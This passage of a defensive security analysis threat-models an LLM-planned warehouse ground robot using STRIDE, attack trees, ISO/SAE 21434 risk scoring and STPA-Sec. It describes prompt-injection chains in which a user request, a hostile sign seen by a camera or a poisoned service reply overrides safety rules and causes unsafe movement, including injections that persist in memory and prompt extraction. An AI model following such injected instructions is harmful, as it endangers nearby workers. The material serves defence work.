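In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst considers an origin, a destination and what passes between them. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, give the example of a home monitoring system where a sensor sends readings to a gateway. If nothing logs the exchange, the gateway can deny having received a reading. An analyst who looked only at the gateway would have less reason to consider this threat.

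In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues describe three problems with looking for threats one element at a time. First, the analyst may miss a threat to an element that takes part in several exchanges. In their example of a social network's database, the records it returns can identify the people in them, and the queries it receives can identify the person asking. An analyst who considers the database only once may find one of these threats and miss the other. Second, the analyst may waste time on threats that apply only when data flows the other way. Third, the analyst may record the same threat at the sender, on the flow and at the receiver.

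P5 on the ground robot receives video from the site camera (DF13) and sensor data from the robot (DF9). An analyst who asks only once whether someone could feed P5 false data might think of a fake camera and overlook false data from the robot's sensors. Checking each flow separately makes the analyst consider both.

A diagram always has fewer interactions than elements, since every flow is also an element. In the ground robot's diagram, 26 of the 40 elements are flows. Sion and colleagues note that the number of threats may still stay the same or rise. The procedure also needs a larger table, which Shostack calls "too complex to use without a reference chart handy" in his textbook, as quoted by Mbaka and Tuma. Controlled experiments haven't settled which procedure works better.

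Nagaraja and colleagues simplify the procedure by examining only the 14 flows in the six crossings and applying the short per-element table to each flow and the elements at its ends. The flows give 14 × 3 = 42 pairs. The elements at their ends are all five external entities and every process except P4. Counting each of these elements once adds 40 pairs, for a total of 82.

The other 54 pairs belong to P4, the three data stores and the 12 remaining flows. It makes sense to examine them later because, as Shostack notes, threats tend to cluster at trust boundaries. Microsoft's 2006 article recommends spending less effort on a flow that stays inside a boundary, but still some, because the team may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Its example is a database that turns out to be on a different machine from the program that uses it. The same would happen on the ground robot if a team moved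 D1 to another server.

### Which attackers the analysis covers

Nagaraja and colleagues consider attackers who have access to the network, control an outside service, or can change what a camera sees. They also consider users, who may not realise that a request is harmful, and people with enough time alone with the robot to insert hardware. The analysis treats E5 as untrusted too.

Attackers may combine these abilities, but none of them can run privileged code on the system at the start. Some of the threats therefore require an earlier break-in. For example, P3 may keep the password for the LLM service in unprotected memory, but only someone who has already broken into the edge server could read it.

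The analysis leaves out attacks on the model's training and supply chain, physical destruction of the robot, and the capabilities of nation-states. It covers a single ground robot, so it doesn't consider one robot deceiving another. Nagaraja and colleagues expect the priorities to change on other machines. A drone, for instance, is harder to tamper with by hand but depends more on satellite positioning and a long radio link.

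They also inferred each threat from the robot's design, sometimes with support from an attack that other researchers carried out elsewhere, but nobody has tested these threats on this robot.

### Crossings (i) and (ii): the operator and the cloud LLM

The operator's request reaches P1 at crossing (i) as ordinary language. P1 can check the request's form but can't distinguish an honest request from a hostile one, so prompt injection can enter through the same channel as legitimate requests. If the hostile text is in an uploaded file, the user may not know it is there.

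A stolen password is especially useful to an attacker here because it gives an outsider the operator's access to the planner. P1 can't detect the deception from the request alone, since the request comes from a valid account.

Crossing (i) also carries the status reports that let a person supervise the robot. An attacker who alters a report on DF2 can hide dangerous behaviour. If the altered report lists the pallet as delivered, the operator has no reason to press the stop button, even if the robot is somewhere else.

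Nagaraja and colleagues call DF6, which carries the plan at crossing (ii), the most consequential flow in the architecture. An attacker on the network could replace a safe plan with a harmful one. Encryption and a check of E5's identity would make this much harder, but E5 could still write an unsafe plan and send it over a secure connection.

The outgoing prompt on DF5 is valuable to an eavesdropper because it combines the task, the scene, the session history and the safety rules. An attacker might also get E5 to reveal the rules and the robot's available skills, which would help them plan a more precise attack.

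The reply can harm the edge server as well as the robot. P3 converts the reply into structured data, and if it does this carelessly, a crafted reply could make the server run the attacker's code, which would put the attacker inside TB1. A prompt could also trigger very long reasoning or repeated tool calls, which would run up costs and eventually make P3 stop responding.

### Crossings (iii) and (iv): the site camera and outside services

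P5 treats the site camera's video as an accurate view of the workspace, even though the camera is outside the system's administrative control. An attacker could substitute another video source at crossing (iii), or alter frames in transit to add an obstacle or remove a real one. Neither attack requires knowledge of how P5's vision model works.

Adversarial examples, which do exploit the model, and visual prompt injection enter by the same route.

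A more conventional threat is that a crafted frame could exploit a flaw in the image-decoding software and run code on the edge server. Nagaraja and colleagues give CVE-2016-3714 as an example of a buffer overflow (writing more data into a piece of memory than it can hold), but the reference they cite describes it as insufficient input filtering in the image software ImageMagick. The threat remains either way, because P5 has to process whatever the camera sends before any later component can judge the content.

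Crossing (iv) has two routes to outside services. On P2's route, a false map or weather report can lead to a bad plan. On E5's route, which the edge server can't observe, a service's reply can carry hostile instructions.

Information can leave by that hidden route even if the attack began elsewhere. For example, a sign in front of the site camera might cause E5 to send details of the robot's task to a server the attacker controls. The hostile words would enter at crossing (iii) and the leak would occur at crossing (iv), so an analyst who studied either crossing alone could miss the connection. The routes also share an ordinary weakness, since an outage at E4 can delay planning.

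### Crossings (v) and (vi): the wireless link and the surroundings

Nagaraja and colleagues list 38 threats in detail for crossings (i), (ii) and (v), and 16 of them are at crossing (v). Crossing (v) has this many partly because it connects two complex processes, P2 and P6, and partly because commands that pass through it produce movement.

An attacker on the wireless link could alter a command on DF7, but false information travelling the other way can be just as harmful. If a message on DF8 falsely reports that the robot has avoided an obstacle, P2 will base its next decision on the wrong position and can then send a genuine command that causes a collision.

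Jamming the link cuts off the robot's guidance, stops new sensor data from reaching P5, and keeps P2 from receiving reports of what the robot has done.

Crossing (v) is also where an unsafe plan from any earlier attack turns into commands. In this design, P2 doesn't check whether a speed or destination is within safe limits. It also doesn't check whether a skill belongs to the current task, so E5 could request an action that the robot can perform but the operator never wanted.

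At crossing (vi), each sensor has its own weaknesses. A false satellite signal gives the robot the wrong position, while false lidar points make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. Sound at the right frequency can disturb the motion sensor and make the robot misjudge how fast it is turning. A bright light can blind a camera. These attacks don't require network access, because the sensors have to respond to the physical world.

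All these threats affect what the robot senses (DF11). Nagaraja and colleagues say little about threats to its physical action (DF10), although their table gives that flow three ticks too. A bystander could tamper with the action by holding the robot or pushing it off course, learn about its task by watching where it goes, or block its path to keep it from working. A team that followed the table strictly would consider these threats, even though none of them needs an entry in a cybersecurity catalogue.

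### Why nobody could reconstruct an accident

Repudiation threats appear at every crossing. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no component keeps tamper-evident logs, which show whether someone has changed them.

If the robot hits a shelf, the operator could deny having sent the request that led to the collision. E5 provides no cryptographic proof of the plan it returned, and the site camera doesn't sign or timestamp its frames. Investigators couldn't establish whether the cause was the operator's request, E5's plan, false sensor data or someone on the network.

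Ordinary logs would help with honest mistakes, but an intruder could edit them. A tamper-evident log would add a data store to the diagram, and that store should be ticked for repudiation. Even a complete log on the edge server would not include E5's own queries to E4.

### Three attacks from entry to movement

On a robot, analysts need to trace a threat's consequences because a strange sentence in a prompt could end in a harmless refusal or a collision. Microsoft's 2006 article advised analysts not to get too caught up in tracking down every consequence. That saves time with ordinary software, where fixing the original problem may be enough. Nagaraja and colleagues instead trace three attack chains through the diagram. The routes below begin where the hostile content enters.

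| Attack chain | Route | Crossings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injection by a user | E1 → P1 → P2 → P4 → P3 → E5 → P3 → P2 → P6 → E2 | (i), (ii), (v), (vi) |
| Hostile content seen by the site camera | E3 → P5 → P4 → P3 → E5 → P3 → P2 → P6 → E2 | (iii), (ii), (v), (vi) |
| Poisoned reply to the LLM's own query | E4 → E5 → P3 → P2 → P6 → E2 | (iv), (ii), (v), (vi) |

In the direct injection, a user submits a transport job that looks ordinary but includes wording meant to override the safety rules. P1 accepts the job because its form is correct, and the request follows the usual route to E5. If that wording overrides the rules, E5 returns a plan that might, for example, send the robot into a restricted area, and P2 turns the plan into commands as it would any other plan.

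The design is weak because nothing between P1 and P6 independently checks whether the plan is safe. P4 assembles whatever it receives, P3 passes on whatever comes back, and P2 checks only whether the plan is well formed. Safety therefore depends entirely on E5 not following the attacker's instruction.

Nagaraja and colleagues call this the shortest path from an outside attacker to unsafe movement. However, the poisoned reply passes through fewer elements, and an attack that alters commands on DF7 passes through fewer still. The direct injection may be the easiest attack for a person with an account.

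The camera chain starts with hostile content in the camera's view, which reaches E5 in P5's scene description. If E5 treats that content as an instruction, the resulting unsafe plan follows the same route to the wheels.

The data passes through four crossings here. Nagaraja and colleagues count five because they start at crossing (vi), near where the attacker places the content. But they define (vi) as the connection between the robot and its surroundings, and this camera isn't on the robot.

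The system is vulnerable in this case because it translates an image into language and then uses that language to plan. Nagaraja and colleagues contrast this with ordinary perception systems, in which they say an altered image can only cause an object to be misidentified. This understates the danger of misidentification, since failing to recognise a person can be enough to cause an injury. But translation does give the attacker more control. An adversarial patch might hide a barrier, while words in the prompt could change where the robot is going.

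The poisoned-reply attack begins with a normal planning request. E5 looks something up through E4, and the reply contains the false notice that obstacle-avoidance rules are suspended. E5 then uses this notice in its plan.

This exposes a path by which outside content can influence the robot without passing through anything its operators can inspect. An attacker who controls a service that E5 consults could use this path without an account, access to the robot's network or physical access to the site.

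The evidence for the chains varies. Nagaraja and colleagues cite two studies in which direct injection made robots take harmful actions. For the camera chain, they cite attacks on models that read images, and for the poisoned reply, attacks on ordinary LLM applications. Liu and colleagues list later work on hostile signs and robots that provides some of the missing evidence for the camera chain. The complete route for the poisoned reply is still an inference, though a well-founded one.

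All three routes end with E5, P3, P2, P6 and E2, so a check on the plan or the commands along that stretch could interrupt all three, wherever the hostile content entered.

### An attack tree for direct injection

An attack tree shows what an attacker has to achieve to reach a goal. The goal is at the root, and branches divide it into smaller goals. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced the notation to a wide audience of programmers.

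Nagaraja and colleagues draw a tree for the direct injection. Its root is unsafe movement, and three conditions below it are joined by an AND:

$$G = A \wedge B \wedge C$$

*A* means the attacker gets a hostile instruction into the system. *B* means E5 turns the instruction into an unsafe plan. *C* means no check stops the plan before P2 sends the commands. If any of the three is false, this attack fails.

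The analysis of crossing (i) suggests several ways to achieve *A*:

$$A = A_1 \vee A_2 \vee A_3 \vee A_4$$

In an attack tree, four OR branches could stand for a malicious operator, a stolen account, a request altered on the network and a file with hidden instructions. Stronger passwords would make a stolen account less likely, but the attacker could still use the other three routes. If the branches were joined by AND instead, the attacker would need all four, so blocking any one would stop the attack.

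Unlike the other two conditions, *C* is already true in the design as drawn, so the attacker doesn't have to bring it about. It is also the condition the robot's developers can change most directly, because they control P2 but can't retrain E5.

A real check will probably catch only some unsafe plans. The chance that the attack succeeds is

$$P(G) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

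where the vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the chance that the checks miss an unsafe plan once E5 has produced one. If that chance falls from 100% to 10%, successful attacks also fall to a tenth of their former number, provided the attacker does nothing differently. An attacker who can keep trying will look for plans that the check misses. A plan that goes to the wrong bay at a normal speed might be one of them.

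Liu and colleagues point out that the robot must also be able to carry out the plan, a condition that these three leave out. Many attacks that succeed against a language model fail physically because the robot lacks the necessary skill, can't reach the object or has controls that prevent the collision. Adding this condition as a fourth AND branch would help a team judge which hostile requests could do harm on its own machine. It would also make the contents of D2 part of the security analysis, because every skill the robot doesn't need gives an attacker another possible action.

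The tree covers only one way to cause unsafe movement. If the developers put the check in P2, it won't stop someone who alters a command on DF7 afterwards. A check in P6 would run later, but someone who replaced the robot's internal software could disable that check.

### How one injection can keep coming back

Each attack so far has begun and ended within one round of planning. An attack can last longer if hostile text gets into D1, because P4 reads from that store whenever it builds a prompt and may include the text in later prompts.

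Suppose the site camera captures a hostile sign and the system saves P5's description of the scene in D1. After someone removes the sign, the camera no longer sends the words, but E5 may still receive them as part of the session's history, so the attacker may need to influence the system only once.

How long the injection lasts depends on the design. If the system clears D1 after each job, that should remove the injection too. Hostile content in D3 would probably last longer, because D3's standing instructions apply to every job. It would also be harder for E5 to reject, since it would appear among the developers' own rules.

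Liu and colleagues describe a further risk in robots that summarise their experience or save successful plans for reuse. A summary can preserve the attacker's instruction in shorter form, and the robot may later retrieve it as something it has learned. Searching the memory for the original words might then miss it. Only 2 of the 58 attack records in their survey cover context and memory, so there is little evidence of how often such attacks work on robots.

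Checking the six crossings doesn't reveal this problem, because no flow that passes through them starts or ends at D1. Nagaraja and colleagues raise it only after tracing the chains. STRIDE-per-element would have revealed it sooner, since its table lists tampering as a threat to data stores. A team could therefore start with the crossings and then apply this shorter table to the remaining elements.

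### Recording the whole attack

A list of crossings shows where an attack travels but not how it works. Liu and colleagues' four-part record adds this information by naming the first boundary an attack compromises, its mechanism, its path and its effect. The path is itself a sequence of later boundaries:

$$P = (B_1, \ldots, B_k)$$

The table applies the record to the ground robot, using their codes for attack surfaces. The last row covers a sign whose words remain in D1.

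| Attack | Entry | Mechanism | Path | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile request | AS02, user instruction | Direct prompt injection | AS08 planning, AS09 action | Robot enters a restricted area |
| Hostile sign | AS04, physical semantic environment | Indirect prompt injection | AS05 perception, AS08, AS09 | Robot enters a restricted area |
| Poisoned reply | AS03, context and memory | Indirect prompt injection | AS08, AS09 | Robot ignores obstacles |
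| Sign remembered in D1 | AS04, physical semantic environment | Indirect prompt injection | AS05, AS03, AS08, AS09 | Robot repeats the unsafe behaviour |

The path for the signs includes AS05 because the words pass through perception, even though the camera works correctly. Liu and colleagues write their example of such an attack the same way.

The record also distinguishes two attacks on memory that look the same once they reach the prompt. If the system saves a sign's words in D1, the entry is AS04 and memory is part of the path, so the team has to ask why the system saved a stranger's words. If an intruder edits D1 directly, memory is the entry, and the team has to ask how the intruder got into the edge server.

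The entry for the poisoned reply depends on similar details. AS03 fits if E4 sends hostile content and E5 accepts it as context. If an attacker impersonates E4 on the network, the first failure is in verifying the sender, so the threat belongs under AS10, the surface for networks and outside services.

The same format can describe attacks that Nagaraja and colleagues exclude. Liu and colleagues give the example of a VLA with a backdoor that a visual trigger activates. The attack enters through the supply chain (AS01) and goes through perception to action, with no planning step.

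The codes give locations less precisely than the diagram does. AS08 covers the plan whether P3 or P2 holds it, but a developer needs to know which of the two should check it. Adding the element and flow labels to each record solves this. The entry for the hostile sign would then read "AS04, through E3 and DF13", and the path would show that the words joined the prompt at P4 and the plan became commands at P2.

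## How are threats ranked and turned into defences?

Applying STRIDE to the ground robot produces 136 questions, and one question can lead to several threats. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University lists "threat explosion" among the drawbacks of STRIDE and LINDDUN. No team can deal with every threat at once, and many aren't worth the effort, so teams need to rank them. Most methods do this by estimating how much harm each threat could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out.

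How threats rank depends on the system. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, rank threats to LLM software by severity and identify which ones matter for each kind of application. For a chatbot, a leaked prompt may be a serious loss and one garbled message only a nuisance. On the ground robot, one altered message can put somebody in hospital, so injuries need a separate scale from lost records or downtime.

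### How carmakers assess risk

The car industry already has a procedure for this, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It is the subject of much of ISO/SAE 21434, a standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles that ISO/SAE (2021) issued to replace an older guidebook, SAE J3061. United Nations rules on vehicle approval also require a risk assessment, and Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, expected 54 countries to adopt those rules into law.

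The standard doesn't cover warehouse robots, but its procedure suits them. Lautenbach and colleagues say their version of the procedure, HEAVENS 2.0, needs only minor adjustment for medical devices or industrial systems. The applications that would demonstrate this aren't public.

A team first lists what it needs to protect and describes the damage scenarios, which are the harmful results for a road user. It then identifies the threats that could cause each scenario and the paths an attacker could take. It rates the damage in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as severe, major, moderate or negligible. It rates the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, usually based on the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. If a threat has several paths, the team uses the rating of the easiest one.

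Teams combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. They may choose their own method, but the standard includes an example matrix. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this matrix.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
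| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard's example, a forged signal turns off a car's headlamps at night and the car hits a tree. The impact is severe and the feasibility is medium, so the risk is 4. Flooding the system with messages so that the headlamps stay on low beam has a moderate impact and low feasibility, so the risk is 2.

The HEAVENS 2.0 matrix is stricter. Its risk values are one higher in 11 of the 16 cells and never lower, so a risk of 4 means little unless the team says which matrix it used.

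### Two threats on the ground robot

Suppose an attacker near the site alters a command on DF7, and the robot drives into a worker. In a second attack, hostile text in an outside source gets E5 to send away parts of the prompt it received on DF5. HEAVENS 2.0 leaves out time and scores each of the other four feasibility factors from 0 (very demanding) to 3 (easy). With equal weights, feasibility is

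$$A = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{3 \times 4}$$

A result of at least 0.6 but below 0.8 is medium, and a result of 0.8 or more is high. The table uses this formula with the standard's example matrix. People working near the robot take the place of road users, and the financial row covers the company that runs the robot. All the ratings are illustrative because nobody has assessed a real robot of this design.

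| | Altered command | Leaked prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Proficient, 2 | Proficient, 2 |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted, 2 | Restricted, 2 |
| Opportunity | Large, 2 | Unlimited, 3 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 2 | Standard, 3 |
| Feasibility | 8/12 = 0.67, medium | 10/12 = 0.83, high |
| Safety | Severe, risk 4 | Negligible, risk 1 |
| Financial | Moderate, risk 2 | Moderate, risk 3 |
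| Operational | Major, risk 3 | Negligible, risk 1 |
| Privacy | Negligible, risk 1 | Moderate, risk 3 |

The altered command ranks first, with a risk of 4 against 3, even though it is harder to carry out. But if the team decides that the attack takes an expert, the sum falls to 7, feasibility drops to low and the two threats tie at 3. Lautenbach and colleagues report that unclear guidance on such ratings leads to long discussions, and that different groups reach different results. In a tie, it seems sensible to deal with the threat to safety first.

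The leaked prompt has a negligible safety rating only if the attack ends with the leak. If an attacker uses the stolen rules to write a better injection, the team should rate the leak as a step in an attack that can lead to a collision.

Combining the four categories into one score can understate an injury. HEAVENS 2.0 addresses this by giving some categories more weight, but its worked example, a truck's speed limiter, gives the driver's safety and the fleet owner's finances the same weight of 10. With those weights, a scenario that killed the driver and had no other effect would score 0.43, just under the 0.45 needed for "severe". Rating each category separately, as in the standard's headlamp example, avoids this problem.

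HEAVENS 2.0 also has a shortcut for a first pass. It gives attacks that need physical access a low feasibility rating and remote attacks a high one, so that a team can quickly set aside minor threats. A hostile sign doesn't fit either description, because the attacker has to visit the site but never touches the robot. A team that counted this as physical access might dismiss the threat. Under the full method, a sign in a public corridor would probably get a high feasibility rating, since the attack takes little skill and no special equipment.

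Benyahya, Collen and colleagues likewise argue in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing methods suit conventional vehicles better than automated ones. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on revising the standard to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The revision is meant to clarify how a vehicle relates to external systems, presumably including an outside company's LLM, but to leave the systems themselves to other standards.

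### Why a general severity score can miss an injury

Security teams often rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which is still common, the impact score covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw in a wireless module therefore gets the same base score in a toy car as in a half-tonne robot. Version 4.0 lets analysts record effects on safety, but only as an optional addition.

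An assessment of a heating network shows how much this can leave out. In 2024, malware called FrostyGoop cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026) modelled that kind of attack in *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*. They scored one possible weakness, poor login protection on an operator's control screen, as having no effect on availability. That score can be correct for the screen, which keeps working while an intruder uses it, but people could still lose their heating.

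CVSS also scores individual flaws, but many of the ground robot's problems aren't flaws in that sense. For example, E5 reads a stranger's sign and the operator's request in the same prompt, which no software update can fix.

### Putting a number on the whole system

ASTRAL, a tool by Huang, Poskitt and Shar, accounts for physical harm by adding hazards to the model as separate items. An LLM first reads any existing diagrams of the system and writes a structured description of its parts, data flows and trust boundaries. It then generates threats and an attack tree. Finally, the tool builds a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The nodes are assets, vulnerabilities and hazards, so a weak login can raise the probability of a heating failure several steps away.

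The risk score is the product of two results from the network:

$$R = P(\text{successful attack}) \times P(\text{severe impact})$$

| System | Successful attack | Severe impact | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Municipal heating | 34.04% | 62.04% | 21.12% |
| Medical sensors and records | 62.14% | 63.00% | 39.15% |
| Solar power inverters | 8.58% | 57.72% | 4.95% |

The method is less precise than its decimals suggest. In the solar example, the tool's calibration step raised the probability for one weakness, physical access to an inverter's settings, from 11% to 48%. The model's structure can also change. At a higher randomness setting, the LLM identified an average of 7.5 trust boundaries in the heating system, up from 5.1.

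Fourteen security practitioners from the first author's professional network tried the tool and rated it 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness. The study didn't measure whether the risk scores were right. Using the scores to compare two versions of one model, such as the robot with and without a check on its plans, is more defensible than relying on a single score, because errors in the shared assumptions partly cancel out.

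### Borrowing scores from a catalogue

Marques and colleagues link STRIDE to CAPEC, a MITRE catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns, each with ratings for severity, likelihood and the skill required. A team finds the pattern that matches its threat and uses that pattern's ratings instead of inventing probabilities.

They tested the idea on the standard's two headlamp attacks. For the flooding attack, they got a risk of 2, the same as the standard. For the forged signal, they got 3, while the standard's example gives 4. They attribute the difference to how they rate feasibility and suggest that 3 may be more realistic.

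Their tables suggest a different cause. CAPEC rates the Bluetooth attack's severity as "high", the second of five levels, while the standard rates the crash as severe, its top level. If CAPEC had given the attack its top rating, their matrix would also have produced a 4. CAPEC describes an attack on Bluetooth in general, so its severity rating can't account for the fact that this link controls a car's headlamps.

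The match on the flooding attack is also doubtful. As printed, the method adds points when an attack requires more skill, which makes difficult attacks look more feasible. If easy attacks scored higher instead, the flooding attack would score 3 and no longer match the standard. Once the scoring is fixed, catalogue ratings can save time on feasibility, but the team still has to work out the physical impact for its own machine.

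### Assessing risk before looking for threats

All of these methods can rank a finished list of threats. An alternative is to decide what matters most and look for threats only there. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches at the vehicle maker Volvo, with seven experts in two teams.

Two teams analysed a phone app that installs software updates on a vehicle through a Wi-Fi adapter. They had three hours of training and up to six hours for the work. One team used STRIDE-per-element and ranked the threats afterwards. The other used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first mark the important assets on the diagram, the protection each one needs and the protection that already exists. They then follow those assets from end to end and skip threats to less important goals or to parts they assume are protected.

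| | Threats first | Risk first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team members | 3 | 4 |
| Correct threats, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct threats, low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |
| Entries too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |

The risk-first team found twice as many high-priority threats at a similar rate per hour, including all four that the other team found. It did not find them sooner, because it spent the first day on the diagram. It also missed some less serious threats that the other team found, partly because it followed eSTRIDE's instructions to skip the places where they occurred. The threats-first team finished about an hour early and left many entries undeveloped. For example, it noted that someone could hack the phone but did not explain how.

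Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and the other team's expert on the system arrived half an hour late on the second day of analysis. Some of the researchers had also created eSTRIDE. But the result held up in a larger comparison of two industrial cases. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) again found about the same number of threats with each method, and twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE.

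On the ground robot, a risk-first team might start with the movement commands and trace them back from the wheels through P2 and P3 to everything that E5 reads. It would reach the hostile sign quickly. But if the team had assumed that DF13 was protected because the video is encrypted, it could skip the sign altogether.

### Starting from unsafe actions

STPA-Sec goes further back than eSTRIDE and starts with the losses that nobody wants, such as an injured worker. It extends a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Instead of a data-flow diagram, the team draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. For each command, the team then considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

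- The controller doesn't give it when it should. For example, P2 sends no stop command when a worker steps into the aisle.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't, as when the robot drives off while someone is loading it.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The robot might lower a pallet before it reaches the rack.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long. For instance, the robot keeps driving on its last command after losing the link.

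The team looks for causes only after this step, and these can include attacks, faults and bad timing. This can reveal dangers that STRIDE does not cover. Suppose P5's scene description was accurate when it was made but is three seconds old when the robot moves, and a worker has since entered the aisle. Nobody has forged, altered or blocked anything, so an analyst who checks each flow against STRIDE may find nothing wrong. An attacker who learns of the delay could exploit it by increasing the load on E5. Data-flow diagrams are also weakest at showing timing, so the two methods complement each other here.

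STRIDE is better than STPA-Sec at finding threats that don't change what the robot does, such as a missing log or the leaked prompt, after which every command may still be correct. A team using STPA-Sec could list the loss of confidential data at the start, but its diagram of commands and feedback gives little help in tracing data that doesn't control anything. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* rebuilds the method around data flows and compares the new version with the original on a digital car key.

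For the ground robot, a team could apply STPA-Sec to the few commands on DF7 and use STRIDE for everything else. That would put the extra effort where mistakes can injure people.

### From threats to controls

Once a team using ISO/SAE 21434 has a risk value, it decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. To reduce a risk, the team writes a cybersecurity goal, such as "only P2 can command the robot". To share or accept one, it writes a claim that explains why the remaining risk is tolerable. Lautenbach and colleagues add that the claim should state when to reconsider the decision.

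Most of the goals for the ground robot lead to a change in the diagram.

| Control | Where it goes | What it addresses | What can still get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed, numbered commands | DF7 | Altered or replayed commands | A bad plan that P2 signs |
| Independent plan check | New process between P3 and P2 | Unsafe plans, whatever their source | A danger that its rules don't cover |
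| Limits on speed and area | P6 | Dangerous movement | Harm within the limits |
| Permissions for each mission | P2 and D2 | Skills the job doesn't need | Misuse of a permitted skill |
| Source labels | P4, P5 and D1 | Strangers' words that change the goal | E5's failure to respect the labels |
| Signed logs | New data store | Disputes after an accident | The accident itself |

Signing the commands on DF7 makes the first example threat harder to carry out, because an attacker now needs a secret key. In the illustrative scoring, feasibility might fall from medium to low and the risk from 4 to 3. Lowering feasibility can't bring the risk below 2, because a severe impact gives at least 2 in every column of the matrix. To go further, the team has to reduce the harm. If a speed limit in P6 turned a probable death into a serious but survivable injury, the impact would be major and the risk 2. Lautenbach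 and colleagues consider values of 1 and 2 acceptable in most cases, although a safety engineer may disagree when the remaining harm is a serious injury.

Unlike other commands, an emergency stop has to work without a login, so the team should make it easy to send and make sure it can only stop the robot.

The plan check works only if it is independent of the planner. Liu and colleagues describe systems that translate safety requirements into formal logic and reject any plan that breaks them. These checks are predictable, but someone has to write the rules, and nobody can list every danger in advance. Other systems use a second language model to judge the plan. That model may catch dangers that no rule covers, but if it is the same kind of model as the planner and receives the same prompt, the same hostile sentence may defeat both. Liu and colleagues favour combining fixed rules, a learned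 judge and records of where the facts came from.

Limits on movement can be simpler. A robot travelling at speed *v* can stop in time if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} < d$$

where *t* is the delay before it brakes, *b* is its braking deceleration and *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. With a delay of half a second and braking of 2 m/s², a robot at 2 m/s needs two metres. At 1 m/s it needs 75 centimetres. P6 can run this check on every command without understanding the plan. However, it gets *d* from its sensors, so an attacker who hides an obstacle from the lidar also defeats the check. A fixed top speed doesn't have that weakness, but it slows the robot down even in an empty hall.

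Nagaraja and colleagues found that P2 will run any skill that E5 requests. Tying permissions to the mission addresses this gap. For the pallet job, P2 could allow driving, lifting and lowering between the loading area and bay four, and refuse everything else until the job ends. The permissions have to come from the operator's request or a fixed list, because if E5 chose them, an injected instruction could widen them.

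Source labels work only if E5 respects them, but a team can enforce part of the same rule outside the model. P1 could have the operator pick the destination from a menu and send that choice directly to P2, bypassing E5. P2 would then reject any plan that ends elsewhere, regardless of what E5 had read on a sign. This works well for "bay four" but not for "tidy up the loading area", because there the planner has to choose the destinations.

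Without signed logs, nobody can tell which of the other controls failed, though the logs don't directly prevent anything. P1, P2, P3, P5 and P6 would each need to sign what they receive and send.

The defence against the leaked prompt needs fewer new parts. P4 can leave out any names, floor plans and old session history that E5 doesn't need for the current job. The company may then accept the remaining risk, stating that it will reconsider if the provider changes how long it keeps prompts.

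### Where defence research gathers

Liu and colleagues' survey shows which of these places researchers have worked on. A record can cover several attack surfaces, so the columns add up to more than the survey's 58 attacks and 61 defences.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AS01 Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| AS02 User instruction | 15 | 8 |
| AS03 Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
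| AS04 Physical semantic environment | 10 | 5 |
| AS05 Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| AS06 World state | 4 | 8 |
| AS07 Reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| AS08 Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| AS09 Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| AS10 Middleware, network and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| AS11 Other robots | 4 | 4 |
| AS12 Execution control | 5 | 18 |

Three quarters of the defences (46 of 61) work at the action interface, where a plan becomes commands. Only 2 cover middleware, networks and outside services, which include the robot's wireless link and its connection to E5. Execution control has the highest ratio of defences to attacks, 18 to 5. Liu and colleagues think researchers prefer to put a barrier just before the robot moves if nobody can fully trust the model.

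The table counts papers, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a ranking of risks. Researchers often study attacks on images and actions partly because these are easy to test in large numbers. Few papers cover memory, cloud services or fleets of robots, but these may matter a great deal in working systems. The count for networks is low partly because the survey left out most conventional robot security. For example, a team can sign the commands on DF7 with long-established cryptography, none of which appears among the 61 records.

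### What a check at the last step can miss

A check just before movement can stop a dangerous command from any source, but it usually covers only one action at a time. Liu and colleagues cite the SilentDrift attack, in which small errors in a robot's movements add up over a long task. Each movement can look acceptable by itself while the arm or vehicle ends up in the wrong place.

The check also depends on the robot's estimate of its surroundings. If an attacker has falsified the robot's position, the check will approve a move into a restricted area even if the rule about restricted areas is correct.

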